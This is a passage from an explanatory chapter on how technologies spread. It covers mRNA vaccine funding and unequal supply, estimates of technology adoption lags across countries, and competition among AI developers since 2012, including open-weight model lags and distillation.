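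This saved time but meant that a failed vaccine would waste far more money. The US government took most of the risk for Moderna, committing about $955 million to development and trials, then $1.5 billion to buy 100 million doses. Pfizer refused American development money and put about $2 billion of its own at risk, while BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. The United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine, so Pfizer risked a failed trial but already had a buyer.

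The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported six vaccines of three different types. Suppose each has a 25% chance of success and their chances are independent. The probability that all six fail is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 82%. Supporting six mRNA vaccines would have been riskier, because a single problem with the technology could have stopped all of them. The wartime penicillin programme had reduced its risk in the same way by backing both fermentation and chemical synthesis.

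In a 2023 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Hussain Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent $337 million on mRNA vaccines from 1985 to 2019 and about $31.6 billion from 2020 to March 2022, including $29.2 billion to buy doses. The earlier research therefore cost far less, although their total excludes grants that contributed to the vaccines less directly.

### Unequal supply

By the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Two years later, the share in low-income countries was still about a third. These figures cover all types of vaccine, and the mRNA vaccines at first went even more heavily to rich countries. By October 2021, only about a million of Moderna's doses had reached low-income countries, according to the data company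 Airfinity.

Richer countries signed contracts early, some for several times as many doses as they had people. COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines for countries regardless of income, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until January 2022. It relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

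Manufacturing also took time to expand. Before 2020 hardly anyone had needed large amounts of the special lipids, and companies had to learn to mix them with mRNA into uniform particles on an industrial scale. Pfizer and BioNTech halved their 2020 target to 50 million doses because of problems with materials, then made about 3 billion doses in 2021.

India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the World Trade Organization suspend patents on COVID-19 products. Moderna promised the same month not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but this promise did not give other manufacturers Moderna's methods or trained staff. Afrigen, a South African company supported by the World Health Organization, copied Moderna's vaccine in a laboratory by early 2022 without Moderna's help. By then the world no longer had a shortage of vaccine. A patent waiver alone would probably have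 added few mRNA doses in 2021. Requiring the companies to teach other manufacturers in 2020 might have added many.

Storage requirements also favoured richer places. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine at first had to be kept between about −80 and −60°C and lasted only five days in a refrigerator. Moderna's needed about −20°C and lasted 30 days in a refrigerator. Regulators relaxed these limits as the companies gathered data, but other vaccines were still easier to use in rural clinics without reliable electricity.

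### Refusal

Unwillingness to be vaccinated explains little of the vaccination shortfall in poorer countries in 2021. Julio Solís Arce and colleagues surveyed people in ten low- and middle-income countries, mostly before vaccines were available there, and found that about 80% were willing to take one, compared with about 65% in the United States.

In the United States, half of adults had received a first dose by April 18, 2021, four months after vaccinations began. The share didn't reach 70% until August 2, though by May most adults who wanted a dose could easily get one. Supply limited the pace at first, but the remaining adults were increasingly people who had decided to wait or refuse.

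Opinion on the vaccines divided along party lines. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. Once every adult could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The two rates had been similar earlier in the pandemic. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, but the gap was larger in counties with low vaccination rates, so differences in vaccination probably account for much of it.

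Some people had better reasons to hesitate than others. The vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart muscle, most often in young men. Among American boys aged 16 and 17, doctors reported about one case per 10,000 second doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, and most patients recovered. A healthy teenager also had much less to gain from vaccination than a 75-year-old, whose risk of dying from COVID-19 was hundreds of times higher.

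### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths over almost four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

Watson's team built a model of how the virus spread in 185 countries and adjusted it to match estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. They then ran it again without vaccines. Ioannidis's team used a simpler calculation for each age group:

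deaths prevented = people vaccinated × share infected × fatality rate × effectiveness against death

Suppose a million older people are vaccinated, 40% of them catch the virus, 2% of infections would be fatal without the vaccine, and the vaccine prevents 75% of these deaths. The vaccine then saves 6,000 lives. If only 20% catch the virus and 1% of infections would be fatal, it saves 1,500, so halving these two uncertain inputs reduces the estimate by three quarters.

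Ioannidis's team used low fatality rates and did not count people protected by reduced transmission. Watson's team included this indirect protection, but it accounted for only about 4.3 million of the 19.8 million deaths they estimated vaccines prevented. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of those would have died.

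Watson's figure is probably too high. In the model, countries relax their restrictions on the same dates even without a vaccine, but many governments and individuals would surely have been more careful. Ioannidis's figure looks too low. Margaux Meslé and colleagues (2024), working with the World Health Organization's European office, estimated that vaccines directly saved about 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. If that figure and Ioannidis's total of 2.5 million were both right, vaccines would have saved fewer than a million people in the rest of the world, including the United States, Brazil and India.

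### The patent lawsuits

Unlike American airplane manufacturers in 1917, the companies that made the vaccines did not form a patent pool. *mRNA-based vaccines and therapeutics* counts more than 9,600 related patents by the end of 2021, connected by a complicated network of licences and partnerships. The large lawsuits began in 2022, after the vaccines had earned tens of billions of dollars.

Arbutus and Genevant sued Moderna that February over its lipid particles. In March 2026, days before the trial, Moderna agreed to pay them up to $2.25 billion, as The Straits Times' *Moderna agrees to pay up to $2.87 billion* reports (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Whether Moderna pays $1.3 billion of this depends on an appeal over whether it or the US government is liable for doses supplied to the government. The full sum is less than 5% of Moderna's roughly $48 billion in past vaccine sales.

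Other disputes continue. In September 2026 a judge in Delaware refused to dismiss Bayer's suits against Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna. According to *Pharma-Aktien*, an article on a German finance website, Bayer says the vaccines copy a method that Monsanto, now owned by Bayer, developed in the 1980s to make mRNA more stable in crops. Sanofi sued Pfizer and Moderna in July. Law360's *GSK, Moderna End COVID Vaccine Patent Fight In Delaware* reports that GSK and Moderna ended their dispute in November by agreeing to license patents to each other.

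These cases are mainly about how to divide money the companies have already earned. They did not keep the vaccines off the market, whereas Watt's patent blocked Hornblower's compound engine. But a small company developing a new mRNA medicine can't easily pay for years of litigation, so the disputes may discourage some research.

### The American reversal

Sales collapsed after the pandemic. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine brought in $37.8 billion in its best year and Moderna's $18.4 billion, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026). Pfizer sold $493 million of its vaccine in the first half of 2026.

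The US government, which had done much to pay for the vaccines, also cut funding for mRNA work. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that the health department cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna, mainly for bird flu vaccines, in May 2025. That August it ended 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections and that the money would go to "safer, broader vaccine platforms", including vaccines made from whole viruses.

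Kennedy was right that protection against infection fades as the virus mutates. But the mRNA vaccines still reduced severe illness. Mutation also weakens whole-virus vaccines, so manufacturers update influenza vaccines almost every year. An mRNA vaccine can be quicker to update.

Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason in February 2026. He said he believed in mRNA, but that companies that had made more than $50 billion from it could pay for their own research. This argument is reasonable for vaccines that people buy every year, but much weaker for a vaccine against a pandemic that may never come, because a company could spend a billion dollars and have nothing to sell. Moderna's chief executive said in January that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing official opposition to immunization.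 An international partnership is giving Moderna $54 million, but Weissman told Undark that private money had so far replaced very little of the lost funding.

Regulators have nevertheless approved more mRNA vaccines, including Moderna's vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus in 2024 and a lower-dose COVID-19 vaccine in 2025. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's influenza vaccine, then reversed that decision within about a week. A panel of FDA advisers later unanimously supported the vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

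### Cancer vaccines

Moderna and Merck are treating cancer with an mRNA vaccine made individually for each patient. They sequence the patient's tumour, select mutations that the immune system might recognize, and make mRNA with instructions for the altered pieces of protein. The patient also takes Merck's Keytruda, a drug that stops cancer cells from suppressing the immune attack.

In August 2026 Merck and Moderna announced the first successful late-stage trial of an mRNA cancer vaccine. The trial enrolled 1,137 people who had undergone surgery to remove melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* gives the detailed results, released in October. After two years, 82.2% of those who received the vaccine and Keytruda were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those who received Keytruda alone. The vaccine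 therefore prevented about one recurrence or death for every eight people treated.

Two years is too short to show how many more patients will survive in the long run. In an earlier trial, the risk of recurrence or death was still 49% lower after five years, but that trial had only 157 patients, according to BioSpace's *ASCO* (2026). The companies hope to start selling the treatment in 2027 and are testing it against lung, kidney and bladder cancer. It may work less well against those cancers, because melanomas tend to have more mutations than most tumours, which gives the vaccine more targets.

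## What data on many technologies and countries show

Economists have estimated how long dozens of technologies took to reach each of more than a hundred countries, and the average is a little over 40 years. A few famous cases can't show what speed is typical because they vary so much. COVID-19 vaccines reached most countries within about a year, while steam power took more than a century to spread through Britain alone. Newer technologies have arrived sooner, but poorer countries still use them much less than richer ones.

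### How economists estimate adoption lags

Few countries recorded when each technology first arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) therefore used yearly national totals to estimate the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, they estimated an average lag of 45 years.

They inferred the date of arrival from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first in percentage terms, because there is so little of it, and then more slowly. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

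ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − T) + terms for national income

Here t is the year, and T is the year the technology arrived in a country. The constant a is higher in countries that use the technology more intensively. The trend b and the curvature c are the same for every country, so Comin and Hobijn estimated them from American data. They then found the a and T that best fit each other country's data. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

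Suppose that, apart from the trend and the effect of income, use grows in proportion to the number of years since the technology arrived. In a country where it arrived in 1950, use doubles between 1960 and 1970 and grows by 50% over the next decade. In a country where it arrived in 1900, use grows by only 17% and then 14% over the same two decades. An economist with data from 1960 to 1980 can therefore tell which country got the technology first. Halving every figure for one country would leave its growth rates unchanged, so low use alone does not make the technology appear to have arrived late.

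An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates, for example, that merchant steamships and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The American date is close to 1807, when Fulton began his steamboat service. The Japanese date is much too late, since Mitsubishi was running steamships between Yokohama and Shanghai by 1875. The formula fits Japan badly because the country lost almost its whole merchant fleet in the Second World War. The estimated dates roughly measure how far behind a country was, and can be decades off from when its first such ship arrived.

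Comin and Hobijn had enough data to estimate adoption dates for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but kept only 836 of the estimates. For nearly a third of the pairs, the estimated date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Discarding these estimates was reasonable, but it probably makes the average lag too long, because it removes dates that are far too early and leaves in some that are far too late.

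### Lags for five technologies

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used a similar method for 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), at the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the sample to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average of 41 years. The three averages are close partly because the studies share much of their data.

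This table gives the average lag in years for five technologies:

| Technology | Counted from | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | First American patent for a steamboat design, 1788 | 110 | 119 |
| Telephones | Bell's invention, 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Passenger aviation | The Wright brothers' first flight, 1903 | 26 | 28 |
| Mobile phones | First call from a portable cellular phone, 1973 | 14 | 14 |
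| Internet | Introduction of TCP/IP, 1983 | 6 | 6 |

The choice of starting event affects the measured lag most for recent technologies. If the count began with ARPANET's first message in 1969, the internet's lag would be 20 years instead of 6.

Fink and colleagues measure solar power's lag from a laboratory cell of 1954, but measure each mobile network generation's lag from its first public or commercial service. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) networks. Some of this difference is real, but the 4G figure leaves out any time between the first laboratory demonstration and the first service.

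The estimate for electric cars is even less reliable. Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans could buy electric cars in the 1890s. They find an average lag of 37 years, with hardly any variation among countries. But their data on electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, so the estimate probably depends more on when the data start than on when the cars arrived.

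### Whether diffusion has sped up

Comin and Hobijn found that when a technology was invented ten years later than another, the delay between its invention and its arrival in a country was on average 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

Part of this trend comes from the choice of data, which ended in 2003 and included a country only if it had more than ten yearly figures. A country that first went online in 1998 had too few figures to be included, so the longest lag the data could show for the internet was about ten years. Steamships are much older, so the data could include Nigeria, which adopted them with a lag of 171 years.

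The speed-up is too large to be explained only by newer technologies having had less time for long lags to appear. Passenger aviation had a century for them to appear, and its average adoption lag was about half the telephone's. Every African country had an internet connection by the end of 2000, 17 years after the introduction of TCP/IP.

But a technology can arrive early and still be little used. Comin and Mestieri fitted trend lines to their estimates, separating 17 rich countries that they call Western, including Japan, from the rest of the world. Their trend lines imply these typical values:

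| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere (Western countries = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in lags fell from 42 years to about 3, while the difference in intensity of use grew. The intensity figures already adjust for people with lower incomes buying less of most things, so the unadjusted differences in telephones or computers per person are larger.

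Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity outside Western countries at 47% of the Western level, and Fink and colleagues put the average for developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. Both averages appear to include the rich countries, which understates the gap. Without them, the figures would be about 36% and 43%.

Fink and colleagues also report that poorer countries are catching up in their use of technologies invented since 1990 and use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced economies. This evidence is weak because it covers only three generations of mobile network and counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. In the ITU's figures, subscribers in poorer countries use far less mobile data than those in richer ones.

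Unequal use of technology may explain much of the inequality between countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in adoption lags and intensity of use produce about three quarters of this widening. Lags contributed more to it in the nineteenth century and intensity more in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity diverged, and bad government or poor schooling could have reduced both the use of technology and incomes.

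Some countries that started late caught up. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, according to Comin and Hobijn. They adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries did, and their incomes per person grew by around 6% a year from 1960 to 1995.

### How jobs spread from pioneering places

New technologies also spread slowly within a rich country. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases linked to new technologies. They found that 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact came from two parts of the United States, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor from Boston to Washington.

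Hiring then spread to other places. VoxEU's *How disruptive technologies diffuse*, the researchers' summary of an earlier version, reports this pattern for virtually every technology they examined. The jobs take about 50 years to disperse fully. That number must be partly extrapolated because, according to INET's *How do tech innovations really spread*, the researchers studied technologies that had affected businesses over only about two decades.

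The first jobs mostly went to highly skilled people, and later ones needed less skill on average. High-skill jobs spread most slowly and stayed concentrated in the pioneering places for decades. So a town far from Silicon Valley may get jobs working with a technology long before it gets many jobs developing it. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein found a similar difference between simple and advanced uses of the internet.

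### Ding's argument about national advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries became economic leaders mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. He thinks training large numbers of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology in many industries matters more than inventing new technologies and dominating the industries that make them, which is the more common explanation for how countries get ahead.

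One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain before the First World War. Germany then led both countries in chemicals, the most science-based of the new industries. Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun factories to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers' associations agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. Electricity spread too late to explain the American lead, since its large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

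The United States had other advantages, though. Gavin Wright showed in a 1990 article that American manufactured exports relied heavily on the country's coal, oil and metal ores, and increasingly so until the late 1920s. American manufacturers also had a huge domestic market without internal tariffs. Americans had invented many of the best machine tools, so this case is a poor test of whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

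Comin and Mestieri's results partly support Ding, because differences in how intensively countries used technologies explain much of the growth in inequality between them in the twentieth century. But most of the countries in their sample were never competing for economic leadership, so the results provide little evidence about why one great power overtakes another.

### Technologies that never spread

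The average lag of about 40 years comes from samples of technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri started from a data set of 104 technologies and chose 25 major ones with good coverage of both rich and poor countries. They assumed that these were representative of all technologies invented in the period. A technology that only a few countries ever used was unlikely to be chosen.

Suppose that of 100 new technologies, 20 eventually reach every country, after an average of 40 years, and 80 never spread beyond a few. A study of the 20 would correctly report an average lag of 40 years. But it would be wrong to expect a new technology to be everywhere in 40 years without knowing which group it belonged to, because the chance that it would ever reach every country is only 20%.

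AT&T began selling its Picturephone video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The number peaked at about 450 in 1973. By contrast, some early forecasts for mobile phones were far too low, so experts have made large mistakes in both directions.

Nuclear power spread quickly at first and then stalled. It supplied about 2% of the world's electricity in 1970 and about 17% in 1990. Its share has since fallen to about 9%, because total generation kept growing while nuclear output hardly changed. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104 that year. About seventy years after the first nuclear power stations opened, about 30 countries have them. Average adoption lags leave out the other countries, because they never adopted the technology.

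American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for the decline. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. High interest rates also hurt nuclear power more than its competitors, because most of the cost of a nuclear plant comes before it sells any electricity.

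Reactors also became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas Theodore Wright's learning curve for airplanes would predict falling costs. Safety rules changed during construction, and American utilities ordered many different designs. The accident then worsened delays and opposition. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that construction costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. France, where the government backed a large programme from 1974, got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990. Nuclear power therefore stalled mainly because of costs and policies that differed between countries, and less because of a fixed limit in the technology.

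### Sudden jumps in performance

Most of the technologies in the earlier sections improved through many small steps, but technical progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched several dozen historical trends for such jumps and measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. In results published in 2020, the group listed ten events that each clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

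The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a sudden jump. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

These results show that progress sometimes jumps, but not how often. The researchers looked partly at cases that people had suggested as likely jumps, so their sample probably contains too many jumps, much as the diffusion studies contain too many successes. Whether a trend looks smooth or sudden can also depend on the measure used.

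A sudden jump did not always make a technology useful at once. Another of the ten was the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858 that was several times as large as any earlier ship. It lost money carrying passengers, and nobody built a longer ship until 1899. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, also laid in 1858, cut the time for a short message from about ten days to a few hours or less, but it failed within weeks. Lasting service began only in 1866, after the *Great Eastern* laid a better cable.

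## Who has developed AI since 2012

Modern AI, like the steam engine and the airplane, has come from many developers who built on one another's work. But the leading companies have published much less since 2023, and only three appear to have held the lead since then. Rivals have usually matched them in a few months to a little over a year.

### From AlexNet to reasoning models

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. The correct label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. AlexNet was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce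 the errors.

Much of what AlexNet needed already existed. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had used similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Fei-Fei Li's research group had collected the labelled photographs. The Toronto team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics chips made for video games and published its methods. By 2014 nearly every team in the contest used neural networks.

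That year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal, improved machine translation with a method called attention. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design based almost entirely on attention. For each word in a text, a transformer scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information about those words. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a well-trained transformer may give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". Earlier language networks mostly worked through a text one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

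In 2018, OpenAI used the transformer to build GPT, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

A model that only predicts text may answer a question with more questions. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had published a remedy in 2017, which was to train on human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, A and B, and a second model learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts their choices:

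probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_A - r_B)))

The logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Google researchers reported in 2022 that large models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but did not explain in detail how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, with its weights and a paper on its methods. DeepSeek had R1 attempt the same problem many times while a program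 checked the answers. Training then made the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

### When the leading companies stopped publishing

OpenAI described GPT-3's size, structure and training data but did not release its weights. Almost two years later, in May 2022, Meta offered researchers the weights of a model it had built at the same size. In March 2023, OpenAI left the size, hardware, training data and methods out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, have also published few details of how they build their best models.

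All three still publish test scores, which are something like the duty figures in Lean's Engine Reporter. But the Reporter also gave the design of each Cornish engine, and these companies don't publish the designs of their models. Their rivals learn that a result is possible but have to work out how to get it.

Secrecy has slowed copying less than one might expect. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a coding test, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after the preview of o1, though R1 did not fully catch up with the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less computing power.

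### Changes of lead and the open-weight lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks.

The leading model changed more often than the leading company, because OpenAI often replaced one of its own models at the top, as when GPT-5 passed o3-pro in August 2025. By the index's scores and release dates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have been the only companies to lead, and OpenAI led for all but about three weeks between June 2025 and June 2026.

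But many of the leads were small. The index counts any higher score as a change of lead, even within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. An earlier set of scores from Epoch AI also put Google ahead for two weeks in February and March 2026. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index at its most expensive setting and tied for first at a lower one, according to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

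An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has newer figures. It counts each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Measuring on release day understates how far behind open models are, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

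How far open-weight models lag also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the usual estimates of the lag may be too short.

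Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open-weight or not, had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7 months.

A model several months behind can still be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models nevertheless constantly have to catch up, because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. Both can be true, since a company that needs routine software may save money with an open model, while one with a harder problem pays for the best model available.

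### The cost of training and the supply of chips

Stanford University's AI Index estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the original transformer cost about $900, compared with $78 million for GPT-4. Hardly any university laboratories could have paid that much.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

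The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Google designs its own chips and controls more AI computing power than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Much of this money is for data centres.

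These four large companies rent much of their computing power to others, so other companies can develop AI too. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon, which both invest in it and compete with it. Small developers also get much of their software free, including PyTorch, which Meta released in 2017 as a set of tools for building neural networks. They can start without designing a chip or writing the basic software, but they depend on a few suppliers for computing power.

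### How knowledge passes between rivals

AI research papers are the closest equivalent to the published results of Cornish engines. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But Lean's Reporter covered good and bad engines every month, while an AI company can publish only what makes it look good and keep its most valuable methods secret.

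Researchers also carry knowledge between employers, as Cornish engineers did when they moved between mines. Sutskever went from the University of Toronto to Google and then helped found OpenAI. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, though one later returned. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The comparison with Cornwall fails because only the new employer gains the knowledge, and a departing employee cannot legally take trade secrets. A company that loses a researcher also gets nothing in return, unlike a member of the aircraft patent pool.

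Open weights resemble Trevithick's unpatented engine in that anyone can copy them, but they don't reveal the training data or the methods. They differ from a patent pool because OpenAI can study DeepSeek's models without releasing its own, and a company can stop sharing whenever it likes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued publicly for open models in July 2024, but Meta didn't release the weights of Muse Spark, its main model of spring 2026. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved in the other direction and opened its models after seeing DeepSeek's success.

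Developers can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means sending it many prompts and training their own model to imitate its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Google complained that someone had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The size of the new model matters more. R1 scored 79.8% on a test based on an American mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

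Distilling a model against its owner's wishes is closer to installing a "pirate" engine, as Cornish mines did in defiance of Watt's patent, than to publishing engine results or pooling patents. However, distillation copies what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. The developer can make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by not selling its best model.

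None of these routes is much like the wartime penicillin programme, in which the American government helped competing companies share results. With AI, the government has instead restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to catch up.

Copying helps leaders as well as followers, since OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too. Epoch AI considers distillation the most helpful method for companies with less computing power, but doubts that it can overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Suppose a company has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and distillation lets it get the same results with a third of the usual amount. It could then match a company that has 30% of the leader's computing power and doesn't use distillation, which would still leave it well behind the leader.

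### Why some companies share and others don't

In *Open source software development*, Nuvolari compares the Cornish engineers with the programmers who built Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read, change and share. He finds that both cases meet the three conditions Allen identified among the Cleveland ironmasters, but AI meets them only in part.

First, no theory could predict how a new design would perform. This is still largely true of AI. Developers can forecast how a larger model's prediction errors will fall, but not exactly which new tasks it will be able to do.

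Second, sharing improved individual engineers' reputations. Linux programmers likewise get public credit for their contributions. AI researchers want credit too, but high pay may now persuade many of them to work without it. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year.

Third, sharing did not threaten the ironmasters' profits. Companies that sell support for Linux also gain from shared improvements. Nvidia similarly gains when anyone's model increases demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their own models, so they have more to lose by sharing.

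This third condition explains a good deal about who publishes, but not everything. Google has many other businesses and still keeps its best models closed, while Moonshot sells access to its models and gives the weights away. Free weights may help a company that is behind attract customers and researchers who would otherwise choose the leader.

Open AI development is also harder to sustain than Linux. Nuvolari cites the programmer Eric Raymond's observation that volunteers can improve a program but need a working version to start from. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux as a student. Nobody can train a leading AI model on a student's budget, so volunteers depend on companies willing to pay for one and give it away. Linux's licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, but many open-weight licences have no such requirement.

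### Whether one developer could pull away

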